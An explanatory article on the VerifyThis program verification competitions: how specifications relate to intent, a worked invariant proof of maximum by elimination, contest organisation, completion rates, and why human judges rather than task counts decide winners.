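# VerifyThis and other human-judged program verification challenges: what machines cannot score, and what that means for provable-safety prizes

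## What does it mean to prove a program correct?

VerifyThis is a series of program verification competitions that began in 2011. Teams receive a programming task in ordinary language and answer it with a formal statement of the requirements, a program, and a proof that the program satisfies that statement. A computer checks the proof, and human judges decide whose answer is best.

Program verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, whereas testing covers only the inputs an engineer chooses to run.

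Most contests between verification tools need no judges. Organisers typically run the tools on a large batch of benchmarks and choose the winner by run time or number of successes, as Ernst, Huisman and colleagues explain in *VerifyThis*. They think only humans can judge the VerifyThis contest. A prize for provably safe software or AI would also need human judges, because somebody would have to decide whether an entrant had proved the right thing, even if machines became very good at producing proofs.

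### From what people want to what a computer checks

Every project starts with an intent, which is an informal idea of what the program's users or buyers need it to do. "Find the biggest number in this list" is an intent, and so is "keep customers' money safe", though the second is much harder to define precisely.

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, in a notation exact enough for a proof to rest on. For a single procedure, it usually consists of a precondition, which must hold before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must hold when the procedure ends if the precondition held at the start. A specification is adequate if every program that satisfies it does what people wanted, and weak if some unwanted programs satisfy it too.

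The program comes next, followed by the proof, which is a formal argument that every run that starts with the precondition true ends with the postcondition true. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects such an argument by mechanically checking whether each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. This check doesn't require any information about what the verified program is for.

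### Maximum by elimination

The opening task of the 2011 contest shows all of this at a size that fits on a page. Bormer, Brockschmidt and colleagues, in *The COST IC0701 Verification Competition 2011*, report that teams had 60 minutes to verify a short method that finds the largest element of an array (a numbered row of values, counted from 0). Written out in words, the method is:

```
start with x at the first index of a, which is 0
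start with y at the last index of a, which is its length minus 1
as long as x and y differ:
    if a[x] ≤ a[y], add 1 to x
    otherwise, subtract 1 from y
the result is x
```

The indices x and y start at the two ends of the array. On each pass, the program compares the elements at x and y and discards the smaller one, or the left one if they are equal, by moving its index one place inward. When the indices meet, the program returns the position of the remaining element.

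The precondition is that the array exists and has at least one element. With an empty array, the program would set y to −1, enter the loop and try to read a[0], which doesn't exist. The postcondition, as Ernst and colleagues print it, is that a[i] ≤ a[r] for every index i, where r is the result, so no element exceeds the one at the returned position. *Find the maximal element in an array*, Filliâtre's solution for the tool Why3, adds that r must be a valid index. The shorter version leaves this implicit, although a[r] has no clear meaning without it.

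Here is the run on the array 3, 9, 4:

| Moment | x | y | a[x] | a[y] | Discarded so far | y − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | nothing | 2 |
| After one pass | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| After two passes | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 3, 4 | 0 |

The program returns 1, the position of the 9. That is a test, and it establishes nothing about any other array. To cover all arrays at once the proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass of the loop. The invariant for this program has two parts:

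- 0 ≤ x ≤ y < |a|, where |a| is the length of the array. The indices stay inside the array and never cross.
- Every element before x or after y is no greater than a[x] or no greater than a[y]. Whatever the program has thrown away, something at least as large still stands at one of the two ends.

In the table, the second part holds at the start because the program has discarded nothing. After one pass, the discarded 3 is no greater than 9. After two passes, the discarded 3 and 4 are both no greater than 9.

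For any array, suppose the invariant holds and x < y. If a[x] ≤ a[y], the program moves x, which discards a[x]. Every element discarded earlier was no greater than a[x] or no greater than a[y], so all the discarded elements, including a[x], are no greater than a[y]. Since a[y] has not been discarded, the invariant holds again. If a[x] > a[y], the program moves y, and the same reasoning works with the ends swapped. When the loop stops, x equals y, so every discarded element is no greater than a[x]. The program returns x, so this is the postcondition.

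So far the argument shows only that the answer is right if the program finishes, which is also true of a program that loops forever. The termination measure, y − x, is a whole number that can't fall below zero and drops by exactly one on each pass, so the loop must end.

Four of the six teams specified and proved the method in the contest. The invariant took some thought even for specialists. The team using KeY, a prover for Java programs, first expected every discarded element to be no greater than a[x] *and* no greater than a[y]. The array 3, 1, 4 is a counterexample, because after one pass the discarded 3 is larger than the 1 now at x. Bormer and colleagues were surprised at how much the teams' invariants varied. The team using the tool KIV, for instance, stated that the maximum always lies in the part of the array still being searched.

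The KIV solution also shows that a proof concerns a mathematical model of the program, which can be simpler than the program itself. At the contest, the team worked with an idealised array whose indices were natural numbers. After the contest, it proved a compilable Java version correct, including that the program never reads outside the array.

### The link that no checker covers

A mistake in an invariant does little harm. The checker rejects the KeY team's "and" version during the proof, and the team tries again. Invariants are used only to build the proof, so the user of the finished program never relies on them.

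A proof can be valid even when the postcondition is mistaken. Suppose a sealed-bid auction gives a tied lot to the earliest bid, and someone uses maximum by elimination to pick the winner. On the bids 9, 3, 9, the program returns position 2, the last bid. No element exceeds a[2], so the postcondition holds and the proof is valid, but the wrong bidder gets the lot. Adding "and no earlier element equals a[r]" to the postcondition would make the proof fail, but only a person who knows the auction's rules would think of adding it. Two teams made a similar mistake on the contest's next task, where they specified the maximum of a tree without requiring that the result occur in the tree.

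The machine checks the program and its proof against the specification. It cannot check whether the specification matches the intent, because the intent is not among its inputs. Ernst and colleagues write that checking whether a solution adequately formalises the requirements is "highly non-trivial" even for expert judges, who must understand both a tool's specification language and what a successful proof in that tool implies.

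Engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks whether a product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether it serves its intended use. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the best-known phrasing, from 1984: verification is "am I building the product right?" and validation is "am I building the right product?" The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has matching definitions taken from the quality standard ISO 9000. In these definitions, verification requires evidence that "specified requirements have been fulfilled", and validation requires evidence that the requirements for "a specific intended use or application" have been fulfilled.

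The word "verification" isn't always used this way. Another definition in the same glossary includes checking that requirements "have been correctly defined", which is validation under Boehm's scheme. So you can't tell from an announcement that a system is "verified" which kind of checking was done. In program verification, the word usually has the narrow meaning, that the program has been proved to meet its specification.

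In *In reply to comments*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the specification as a "logical firewall" between the "pleasantness problem" (would we like to have a machine that meets this specification?) and the "correctness problem" (how do we design one that does?). He valued this separation because the two problems need completely different techniques: symbol manipulation for correctness, and psychology and experimentation for pleasantness. He also granted that the software industry rarely keeps them apart, and perhaps never would. If he was right about the techniques, better theorem provers help only with the correctness problem.

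Practitioners run into this problem too. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) analysed interviews with 29 people who verify software. Eleven said that the method is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or of limited use without them. More than half of the 29 develop tools that they use themselves, so the group was not hostile to verification. On the other hand, 12 described finding bugs in a codebase or in its specification as a success. A failed proof shows that program and specification disagree, and sometimes the specification is at fault. This didn't help in the auction, where the two agreed.

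### Three kinds of tool

The tool affects how much work a proof takes and what kinds of problems it can handle. In an interactive prover such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean, the user supplies the formal statement, a formal account of the program, and the proof, which the user builds command by command while the prover checks each step. According to *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026), these systems can handle almost any program verification problem. However, *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) identifies the labour involved as the limit on how far the approach scales.

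A deductive verifier, such as Dafny, Why3 or KeY, automates much of that work. It reduces the claim that a program meets its specification to a list of logical statements and tries to prove them, usually with an automatic solver. For maximum by elimination, the list follows the argument above: the invariant holds at the start, each pass preserves it, the invariant together with x = y implies the postcondition, and each pass reduces y − x. The user writes the specification and the invariants. Filliâtre's complete solution needs six lines of these annotations around a handful of lines of code, and the proof covers arrays of every length.

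When the solver gets stuck, the user has to add more annotations or write a manual proof, which makes the method harder to distinguish from interactive proving. On the tree task, the KeY team needed over 200 manual interactions, mostly to prove that the result occurs in the tree. Some annotations are optional, since Dafny could infer the termination measure for maximum by elimination. AProVE, a fully automatic analyser of termination and complexity, proved in under five seconds that the loop ends. It proved only termination in the contest, so its result did not show that the answer was the maximum.

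Bounded model checking requires the least work from the user but also covers the least. It automatically checks all behaviours up to a fixed size. The user writes a small test-like wrapper, called a harness, with assumptions about the inputs and assertions about the results. The tool unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, encodes every possible run and the claim that some assertion fails as one large formula, and passes it to a solver. A solution is a concrete failing run. If no solution exists, the program is safe up to the bound. In that case, the tool CPAchecker returns the verdict "true" only if the bound fully unrolls every loop, and "unknown" otherwise, according to its guide, *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024).

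The loop in maximum by elimination runs exactly |a| − 1 times on an array a. Unrolling it five times therefore covers every array of up to six elements, whatever their values, without the user having to supply an invariant, but it does not cover longer arrays.

*Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use the method in 24 open-source projects with 2,005 harness set-ups. Explicit loop bounds appeared in 54% of the set-ups, and the median largest bound was two. Only three projects wrote any loop invariants. A low bound can still cover every iteration of a loop, and the tools can check whether it does. Every project in the study had that check on. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about inputs, which 63% of set-ups made, and on simplified stand-ins for other functions, which 31% used.

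The meaning of a correctness proof also depends on the program's assertions. In *The C Bounded Model Checker*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) show their tool CBMC reporting a successful verification of a function that had no assertions to check. A similar problem affects the University of Freiburg's *elimination max*, a C version of maximum by elimination for automatic checkers. The program creates an array filled with zeros, then searches it without writing anything else into it. A successful check therefore covers arrays of many lengths, but only arrays full of zeros. A comment in the file suggests a loop invariant that contains the mistaken "and" but is true for these arrays.

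## How does an onsite VerifyThis competition run?

### From a two-hour experiment to a yearly event

The format goes back to August 2010, when Peter Müller and Natarajan Shankar ran an informal contest in Edinburgh at VSTTE, a conference on verified software. Klebanov, Müller and colleagues describe it in *The 1st Verified Software Competition*. The organisers presented five small programs and suggested what to prove about each. Teams of up to three people had four hours to think without tools, then two hours to write their solutions. Eleven teams submitted 19 solutions, some of them partial.

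The organisers deliberately named no winner. A committee of three read the solutions and presented their strengths and weaknesses at the conference. The organisers wanted researchers to show what their tools did well, and thought a fair ranking would have required standard conditions and separate groups for, say, automatic and interactive tools.

Two entries show why. Rustan Leino, the author of Dafny, finished three of the five problems. Rod Chapman, who used SPARK, a tool for a subset of the Ada language, finished only the easiest, computing the sum and maximum of an array. But he did it to the standard he would expect of industrial safety-critical code. His proof covered arithmetic overflow, where a result gets too large for the computer's number format, although the rules didn't ask for this. A count of solved problems would put Leino ahead, but integers in Dafny have no upper limit,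 so he never had to deal with overflow.

The teams kept working after the contest, and Klebanov and colleagues concluded that an experienced user could solve any of the problems with any of the systems. The teams differed in how far they got in two hours.

The next contest took place in 2011 at FoVeOOS, a conference on verifying object-oriented software, with support from the European research network COST Action IC0701. *On the Organisation of Program Verification Competitions* (Huisman, Klebanov and Monahan, 2012) explains the organisers' reasoning. They set three challenges for six teams and gave each challenge its own time slot so that they could compare the tools more precisely. They didn't rank the teams either. VerifyThis counts this event as its first edition.

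In November 2011, another group ran a contest that did rank its entrants, by total points. This 48-hour online competition was linked to the 2012 VSTTE conference and drew 29 teams, with 79 participants in total. Its five problems were divided into sub-tasks, each worth a fixed number of points. Two teams scored the full 600 points and won gold medals. Even so, the organisers had warned in advance that some subjectivity in the judging was inevitable.

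Huisman and colleagues thought the online and onsite formats should coexist. Online contests are open to people who can't travel and leave time for bigger problems. At an onsite event, the organisers can see who is on each team and clear up misunderstandings immediately, and the competitors can talk to each other afterwards. Huisman and colleagues also defended small problems against the frequent demand for larger ones. Anyone with a few free hours can repeat a small challenge. With a large one, it's hard to tell how much work went into a solution, because people sleep and teach between work sessions.

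VerifyThis has stayed onsite, apart from a virtual edition in 2021 and some remote participation since. It has been part of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, since 2015. The official site describes the series as annual except for 2020, though its list of events also has no entry for 2013. The 2026 edition was the fourteenth.

### Designing the challenges

Since 2016, a steering committee has invited two new organisers every year. They come from different research groups, and at least one must have competed before. According to Ernst and colleagues, this brings in new ideas, avoids a repeated bias towards one technique, and lets committee members compete in years when they aren't organising.

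Some months before the event, the organisers publish a call for problems. The 2023 call (Siegel and Denis, *VerifyThis 2023*) asked for a short, precise description with separate verification sub-tasks, preferably with a solution, or at least a sketch of why the program is correct. Contributors had to keep the subject to themselves and would get an award if the organisers used their problem. A call may draw few submissions. *VerifyThis 2019* (Dross, Furia and colleagues, 2020) reports that two people sent three problems by the deadline that year, and a fourth came in late.

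The organisers then try to solve the problems themselves. One problem proposed in 2019 was the sorting algorithm from Haskell's standard library. It cuts a sequence into segments that already rise or fall, reverses the falling ones, and merges the segments in pairs until only one is left. The organisers wrote a Python version to test variants, then verified parts in Dafny to see what invariants the proof would need. They decided the whole algorithm was too much for 90 minutes, so they split it in two and told teams to pick the half that suited their tool.

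The first half was about finding the segments. For the sequence 1 4 7 3 3 5 9, the program should produce the segments 1 4 7 | 3 3 | 5 9, which it reports as the cut positions 0, 3, 5 and 7. Teams had to implement the algorithm and then verify three things:

1. The list of cuts is not empty, starts at 0, ends at the length of the sequence and stays within those bounds.
2. Each segment either rises at every step or never rises.
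3. Each segment is as long as possible.

The organisers formally defined the first two tasks. They marked the third as optional and advanced, and left teams to write their own definition. But the third property matters a lot to the program's usefulness. A program that cuts the sequence after every element would satisfy the first two properties, because a one-element segment never rises.

This grading is meant to let beginners manage the first steps, while giving harder ones to people who know the subject well or whose tool happens to fit the problem. In the second challenge of 2019, on building a tree from a sequence, the organisers needed nearly a day to prove that reading the tree from left to right gives back the original sequence. They kept that task but made it optional, and added an easier half that needed no trees.

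The tools differ so much that the organisers also leave many choices open. In the segment challenge, teams could use arrays or lists, and loops or recursion. They could even change the definition of a segment, as long as they adapted the algorithm to match.

The first challenge of the day is usually about arrays. The second tends to involve a more complicated structure such as a tree or a linked list. Since 2015, the third has usually involved concurrency, where several parts of a program run at the same time, but it always has a sequential version because some tools can't handle concurrency. In 2019, the third challenge was to multiply a vector by a matrix of mostly zeros. Twelve teams attempted it, and six worked only on the sequential version.

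Organisers can misjudge a challenge even after a trial run. In 2019, they solved the matrix challenge themselves with a model checker but still underestimated how long it would take. The algorithm is simple, but the proof needs sums over collections and basic arithmetic facts, such as that the order of addition doesn't matter. Many tools lacked ready-made support for these, and most of the teams that fell short got stuck on such details.

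### The two days

On the first day, teams of up to two people work on the three challenges, usually for 90 minutes each. The task descriptions usually include pseudocode, and teams can use any programming language and any verification tool.

The 2017 rules on the VerifyThis site ban help from anyone outside the team. They allow internet access, but not searching for solutions, and they require techniques to be general enough to work on new problems. Teams may modify their verification tool during the competition if they say so in their submission. Many competitors could do this because they develop the tool they use. In 2019, only four of the 13 teams described themselves as non-developers. More recent calls, such as *VerifyThis 2025* (Wies, 2025), allow AI tools as long as teams name them.

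Teams can prepare, since past challenges are public. Before the 2019 event, a team called Bashers expected a concurrency challenge, so they wrote a library for the interactive prover Isabelle to reason about concurrent programs. They got a concurrency challenge, but their library locked each array element separately. This was too fine-grained for the problem, and they struggled to adapt it. The judges still gave them a prize for the library.

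At the end of each slot, teams email their solutions to the organisers, whether or not they have finished. Some send a more complete version later to show how close they were, but the judges assess the version sent at the deadline.

The judges interview each team separately on the second day. In 2019, each interview took 20 to 30 minutes. Beforehand, the teams had filled in a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether their program differed from the pseudocode and whether their proof relied on simplifying assumptions. During each interview, the other teams present their solutions to each other.

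The judges look at correctness, completeness and elegance, and in 2019 they used no fixed scoring formula. They usually award prizes for the best overall team, the best student team and a distinguished tool feature, and they don't rank the remaining teams. In 2026 they also gave prizes for the second-best team, the best one-person team and the "Most Impressive Use of AI", according to VerifyThis' *Latest Awards*.

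Teams can revise their solutions before the organisers publish them. Nine did so in 2019, and one of them produced the only complete solution to the tree-building half of the second challenge, including the optional task.

### How many teams finish

Most teams solve at least part of a challenge, but few solve all of it. Dross and colleagues list the results of 21 challenges from seven editions, leaving out the 2014 event because it ran differently. The share of teams with a complete solution ranged from 0% to 73%, with a median of 14%. The median share with at least a partial solution was 79%. Three challenges received no complete solutions: deleting the smallest element of a search tree (2012), a concurrent sorting algorithm (2017) and matrix multiplication (2019).

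The table below gives the share of complete solutions and the time limit for each challenge. The 2022 figures come from *VerifyThis 2022 Program Verification Competition* by Farrell, Lammich and colleagues.

| Year | First challenge | Second challenge | Third challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 67% (60 min) | 17% (90 min) | 50% (90 min) |
| 2012 | 73% (45 min) | 9% (90 min) | 0% (90 min) |
| 2015 | 7% (60 min) | 14% (60 min) | 7% (90 min) |
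| 2016 | 43% (90 min) | 7% (90 min) | 7% (90 min) |
| 2017 | 10% (90 min) | 0% (90 min) | 20% (90 min) |
| 2018 | 36% (60 min) | 18% (90 min) | 9% (90 min) |
| 2019 | 15% (90 min) | 15% (90 min) | 0% (90 min) |
| 2022 | 0% (120 min) | 0% (120 min) | 6% (120 min) |

The longer slots in 2022 didn't help, because the organisers filled the extra time with harder tasks. In the first challenge that year, teams had to verify an algorithm from space debris removal software that shrinks a three-dimensional image by merging nearby points. The best teams managed two of the five tasks. Farrell and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have added only tasks of normal difficulty.

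These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because "complete" doesn't always mean the same thing. Dross and colleagues count a team called The Refiners as having completed the segment challenge, although it hadn't finished proving that the segments were as long as possible. That proof was optional, but without it, nothing rules out a useless program that cuts after every element.

The organisers also treated bounded results differently from year to year. In 2019, a team using a model checker covered all the tasks in the third challenge, but only up to a fixed input size and number of processes, and the organisers recorded no complete solution. In 2022, a team using the bounded model checker CIVL verified all six tasks in a challenge about a concurrent hash table, but only for two threads that each insert two items. Farrell and colleagues recorded this solution as complete, and it accounts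 for the whole 6% in the table.

Dross and colleagues also tried to find out what makes a challenge hard. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the share of complete solutions from eight properties of a challenge:

- the edition it belongs to
- its place in the running order
- the time limit
- whether the algorithm is sequential or concurrent
- the type of input
- whether the output is simpler or more complex than the input, or of the same kind
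- how the organisers presented the algorithm
- whether the program changes its input in place

Dross and colleagues treated an effect as definite if the estimate was at least two standard errors away from zero. By this test, teams completed fewer challenges in 2015–2017 and 2019 than in the early editions, and fewer later in the day. Challenges were also harder if the algorithm was recursive or only outlined, or if the program changed its input in place. Oddly, sequential challenges came out harder than concurrent ones. They suggest that this could be a fluke, or that most teams did the sequential version of the concurrent challenges.

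The regression is weak evidence for any of this. Most of the properties are categorical, and one with n values needs n − 1 coefficients. The seven editions therefore need six coefficients, the five input types four, the four ways of presenting the algorithm three, and the output two, while concurrency and changes to the input need one each. If the running order, the time limit and the baseline also take one each, the model has 20 coefficients and only 21 challenges to estimate them from. A model this flexible can fit almost any results. The finding that linked lists make a challenge easier, for example, rests on a single challenge.

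Over the seven editions up to 2019, an average of 36% of teams completed the first challenge, compared with 11% for the second and 13% for the third. Tiredness may contribute to the drop, but the organisers also choose an easier problem to start with, and the data can't separate the two effects.

### Who takes part, and what they get out of it

The first editions had about six to eight teams. There were 13 in 2019, and 17 submitted solutions in 2022. *VerifyThis 2023* (Denis and Siegel, 2024) reports that the 2023 event in Paris had 15 teams and required everyone to attend in person. The challenges that year were to reverse a linked list in place and to verify a compact graph representation of true-or-false functions and a concurrent queue. The VerifyThis archive page for 2024 lists the challenges and winners but not the number of teams. The 2025 event, in Hamilton, Canada, allowed remote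 participation. In 2026, 24 teams competed in Turin, according to the French research laboratory LMF, whose members won two of the prizes.

Many participants compete more than once. Jacques-Henri Jourdan, who was on the winning team in 2026, had also competed in 2019. Jonáš Fiala was on the best overall team in 2022, the best student team in 2024 and the second-best team in 2026. The results therefore mostly show what specialists can do with tools they know well, and are little evidence of how an ordinary programmer would do.

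Ernst and colleagues asked about 80 past participants what they gain from the event. Only 16 replied, including one who had never competed. Ten of the 16 were tool developers. All of them had enjoyed the challenges, and the most common benefit was a better understanding of other people's approaches. Seven out of 11 said that features they saw in other tools at the competition had inspired improvements to their own. Twelve used at least three old challenges as benchmarks or to check that changes to their tool hadn't broken anything. Respondents saw progress in areas such as specification languages and proof automation, but none saw a major breakthrough.

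Only 20% of those surveyed replied, and people who disliked the event were probably less likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence about participants in general. It does suggest that the competition meets the first of its two official aims, which is to bring people together. The second aim is to evaluate how usable the tools are in a controlled experiment. Ernst and colleagues think statistically sound conclusions are unlikely any time soon, because few teams take part and those teams differ so much in tools and experience.

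The respondents were less enthusiastic about the interviews with the jury, but the judges rely on them. Without a team's explanation, the judges find a solution much harder to assess and might miss parts of it.

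## Why can the judges not rank teams by counting proved tasks?

Counting proved tasks works when every entrant faces the same formal question. In SV-COMP, a yearly contest for automatic software verifiers, the organisers fix the formal requirement in advance, and nobody may help a tool prove it. VerifyThis teams write the requirement themselves, so two teams can both report a task as proved and have proved different things. Huisman and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the judges therefore also have to decide whether each team's formalisation is adequate, and that there is no canonical one to compare it with.

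### What the judges look for

The official criteria, still listed for the 2026 edition, are correctness, completeness and elegance. Huisman, Monahan and colleagues list the judges' questions in *VerifyThis 2018*. Under correctness, the judges asked whether the formal properties were adequate and whether the proofs fully supported them. Under completeness, they asked whether the team had solved every task, what it had assumed, and whether it had proved termination. Elegance has no entry of its own, but it seems to be covered by readability, automation, novelty, and how the team divided its time between programming, specifying and proving.

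The first challenge of 2018 shows what elegance can mean for a specification. A text editor can store its text in an array with a gap of unused entries at the cursor, so that typing a letter only fills one entry of the gap. Some teams mentioned the gap in their specifications. Mentioning it isn't an error, but anyone who later verifies an editor built on this code would have to reason about the gap too. In a neater specification, the text is the part before the gap followed by the part after it. Eleven teams competed, and the organisers received ten complete solutions to the basic half of this challenge, so counting proved tasks would have separated hardly any teams.

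According to Ernst and colleagues, elegance affects the result much less than the other two criteria, but it can break a tie. The judges generally don't penalise a team for writing many loop invariants or other hints, because a team whose tool needs them has already lost time writing them.

The judges in 2015 had to read the specifications closely, even though *VerifyThis 2015* (Huisman, Klebanov and colleagues, 2016) calls correctness and completeness "relatively objective". The first challenge was to verify a function that decides whether a list starts with a given pattern or with that pattern minus one element. The judges gave full marks to one of the eleven teams that submitted a solution. Several teams left cases out of their postconditions, such as what it means when the function returns false. If a postcondition only covers the result "true", a program that always returns "false" satisfies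 it.

The form that teams fill in before their interviews can reveal such gaps. In 2022, teams had to state separately which tasks they had specified and which they had verified. They also had to state whether the proof covered all valid inputs, whether it made convenient assumptions, such as integers with no upper limit, and whether it depended on anything they hadn't proved. For each missing proof, they had to say whether the tool needed more guidance or couldn't do the proof at all.

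In the 2019 interviews, each team went through its solutions and pointed out what it had and hadn't verified. Dross and colleagues write that the forms contained most of the information the judges needed, so the interviews could focus on what the team found most relevant. The judges then chose the winners in private, using the forms and their notes.

Conversation between judges and teams matters for concurrency, among other subjects. In 2018, teams had to prove that a lock never admits two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) at once. Huisman and colleagues report that several teams modelled each thread as a machine that moves between states, with the number of states ranging from three to seven. With fewer states, more of the code generally happens in a single indivisible step, and the proof doesn't account for anything another thread might do during that step. Both teams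 that used the tool VerCors added extra locking to the program they were meant to verify. None of this would make a checker reject a proof. Ernst and colleagues think that only a dialogue between judges and participants can clarify such details.

### The same task can be easy or hard

The 2019 judges used no fixed score because correctness is relative to a specification. Dross and colleagues explain that the way a requirement is formalised can drastically change how hard it is to prove.

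Ernst and colleagues give the example of a sorted array, which a team can define in two ways:

- Neighbouring pairs: a[i] ≤ a[i+1] for every i < |a| − 1.
- All pairs: a[i] ≤ a[j] for every i and j with i < j < |a|.

For an array of four elements, the first definition makes three comparisons and the second makes six. Both definitions are true of exactly the same arrays. To get from all pairs to neighbouring pairs, just set j to i + 1. The other direction needs an induction:

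1. Choose any i. The neighbouring-pairs definition gives a[i] ≤ a[i+1].
2. Suppose that a[i] ≤ a[j] for some later position j. The definition also gives a[j] ≤ a[j+1], so a[i] ≤ a[j+1].
3. Repeating step 2 reaches every later element, so a[i] is no greater than any of them.

A person barely notices the induction that gets from neighbouring pairs to all pairs, but the automatic solvers behind most deductive verifiers generally don't find inductions on their own. Suppose a program searches a sorted array for 7 and finds a 5 in the middle. It can ignore everything to the left, since no element there exceeds 5. If the precondition is that all pairs of elements are in order, the solver has this fact immediately. If the precondition is that neighbouring pairs are in order, the solver has only the fact that the element just before the 5 is no greater than 5, and the team has to supply the induction.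 A team whose program produces a sorted array can prove that neighbouring pairs are in order and leave the induction to whoever uses the array. A count of proved tasks would give that team the same credit as one that proved all pairs are in order.

Some definitions are also more convincing than others. The second challenge of 2018 was to verify a program that counts the ways to lay a row of 50 red and black tiles, where red tiles must come in blocks of at least three. The program builds its answer from the counts for shorter rows. Some teams defined a valid row by a condition on the tiles next to each red one, while others defined it recursively, as an extension of a shorter valid row. The recursive definition is closer to the program, which probably makes the proof easier, but it gives the judges less independent reason to believe that the program solves the original puzzle.

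The organisers' reports disagree about how many teams finished this challenge. Huisman and colleagues write that no onsite participant completed it. Dross and colleagues put the share of complete solutions at 18%, which would be two of the eleven teams. The two reports share three authors, and neither explains the difference.

The work needed to complete a task also depends on the programming language. A common task is to prove memory safety, meaning the program only uses memory it is entitled to use. In 2019, teams working in C and similar languages spent most of their time on proofs about memory, while teams using higher-level languages could take these properties for granted. If the judges give every team a mark for memory safety, they reward some teams for their choice of language, but if they give no marks for it, they ignore most of what the C teams did.

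Bounded tools make the comparison harder still. One of the 2019 challenges was to find, for each element of a sequence, the nearest smaller element to its left. Team Eindhoven UoT finished all three verification tasks in less than an hour with a model checker, which doesn't need invariants, while several other teams got stuck on the invariant for the third task. But Eindhoven's result covered only sequences of up to six elements with four possible values each, a total of 5,461 including the empty sequence. Team OpenJML proved the same three tasks without such a limit.

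In 2019, OpenJML was the only team with complete solutions to two challenges, but it didn't win a prize. The Refiners won best overall team with one complete solution, most of the optional second half of that challenge, and substantial progress on the concurrent challenge. Dross and colleagues don't say how the judges weighed the two teams.

### The 2022 marking sheet

The judges did count tasks in 2022. Farrell and colleagues describe a marking sheet that gave one mark for each completed task and half a mark for any partial solution. The three challenges had 19 tasks in total. The table compares Team CIVL, which had the most marks, with Acid Jazz, the overall winner.

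| | Team CIVL | Acid Jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge 1, shrinking a 3D image | below 2 out of 5 | below 2 out of 5 |
| Challenge 2, merge sort | 4 out of 8 | 3 out of 8 |
| Challenge 3, concurrent hash table | 6 out of 6 | 3 out of 6 |
| Final result | joint second | best overall team |

The report doesn't give either team's exact mark for the first challenge, but it says that the highest mark was 2 and that three other teams got it, so Acid Jazz had at most 1.5. That limits its total to 7.5, whereas CIVL had at least 10. The marks reported for the second and third challenges show that no other team could have totalled more than 7.5 either. CIVL therefore had the highest total by at least 2.5 marks, but the judges placed it joint second with VerCors Yellow.

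The marks are part of the problem because they don't reliably reflect how hard a task is or how close a team came to finishing it. In the second challenge, teams verified a program that sorts a list and records where each run of equal elements ends. Proving termination was worth one mark, the same as proving that the running time grows no faster than n log n, which no team is reported to have done. A team that has barely started a proof and a team one step from finishing it can both get half a mark.

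The larger problem is that a full mark didn't mean the same thing for both teams. The third challenge was about a hash table, which stores each key at a position computed from the key and tries the next position if that one is taken. Several threads can insert keys at once without locking the table. Teams had to prove, for example, that no key appears twice and that an insertion fails only when the table is full.

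CIVL's six marks held only for two threads with two insertions each. Its check would have missed an error that needs a third thread or a fifth insertion. Larger cases quickly become unmanageable because a bounded model checker has to account for every possible order of the threads' steps. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. Tools avoid checking many of these orders separately, but the number left to check still eventually grows too large.

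Acid Jazz used Viper, a deductive verifier. The team fully verified that a new table is empty and that the operations terminate, and got half marks for two other tasks. Farrell and colleagues explain that Viper could verify tasks completely, but on an abstract model instead of the full implementation. They don't describe the model. A proof about a model carries over to a program only if the program behaves like the model. For instance, if the model treats an operation as a single step, other threads must be unable to interrupt it in the real program.

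So CIVL could miss errors that appear only in larger cases, and the Viper proofs could miss errors in the details that the model left out. Neither guarantee includes the other, and adding up marks can't settle which is worth more. The judges used the marks to see who had solved the most tasks, then compared the nature of the solutions more closely. They say that both approaches have positives and negatives but don't explain why the comparison favoured Acid Jazz, so an outsider couldn't reproduce the decision from the report.

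The report is also inconsistent about the second challenge. It gives CIVL the highest mark and Acid Jazz the next highest, but elsewhere says that Soundproof "ranked highest", having verified memory safety and parts of termination and sorting. This may be a mistake, or the judges' ranking for that challenge may have differed from the marks.

A more detailed points scheme wouldn't remove the need for judgement. The online contest of November 2011 gave its five problems between 50 and 150 points each, and awarded partial points where, for example, a team proved that a path of the stated length exists but not that it is the shortest. Filliâtre, Paskevich and Stump (2012) still say in *The 2nd Verified Software Competition* that the adequacy of a specification "cannot be judged mechanically". The organisers proofread the code and specifications, then ran the tools and inserted errors, so the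 points recorded their judgement. The six medallists scored 590, 595 or 600, and the difference between gold and bronze was under 2% of the total.

### Bias among the judges, and proposals to reduce it

The organisers acknowledge their own biases. Dross and colleagues tried to keep an open mind about approaches unlike the ones they had imagined, but concede that their background, knowledge and expectations may have influenced the judging. Ernst and colleagues add that judges tend to see a solution from the viewpoint of the tools they know. The judges usually have one long day for all the teams, and many are judging for the first time. Teams also like to talk about the best parts of their solutions. Still, the judges often find it fairly easy to pick a winner, and are relieved that they don't have to rank everyone else.

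Rotating the organisers keeps the same bias from recurring every year, but it doesn't correct for the current judges' preferences. It is also one reason so many of them are new to the job.

Ernst and colleagues proposed the self-assessment form, which deals with selective presentation by making every team answer the same questions about what is missing. But a team can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed, and two teams in 2019 had made one without realising. Dross and colleagues suggest also collecting numbers, such as the length of each specification and program. These would be easier to compare across years, although a short specification may be either elegant or incomplete.

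Huisman and colleagues recommend that judges prepare a long list of checkboxes for each problem before the interviews. When a team has an omission the judges did not expect, they add it to the list and recheck earlier teams for it. This should make the first and last interviews more consistent. Asking every team the same questions in a structured interview has a similar benefit and also shows how helpful each tool was. Neither method determines how much one omission should count against another, which was the difficulty with CIVL and Acid Jazz.

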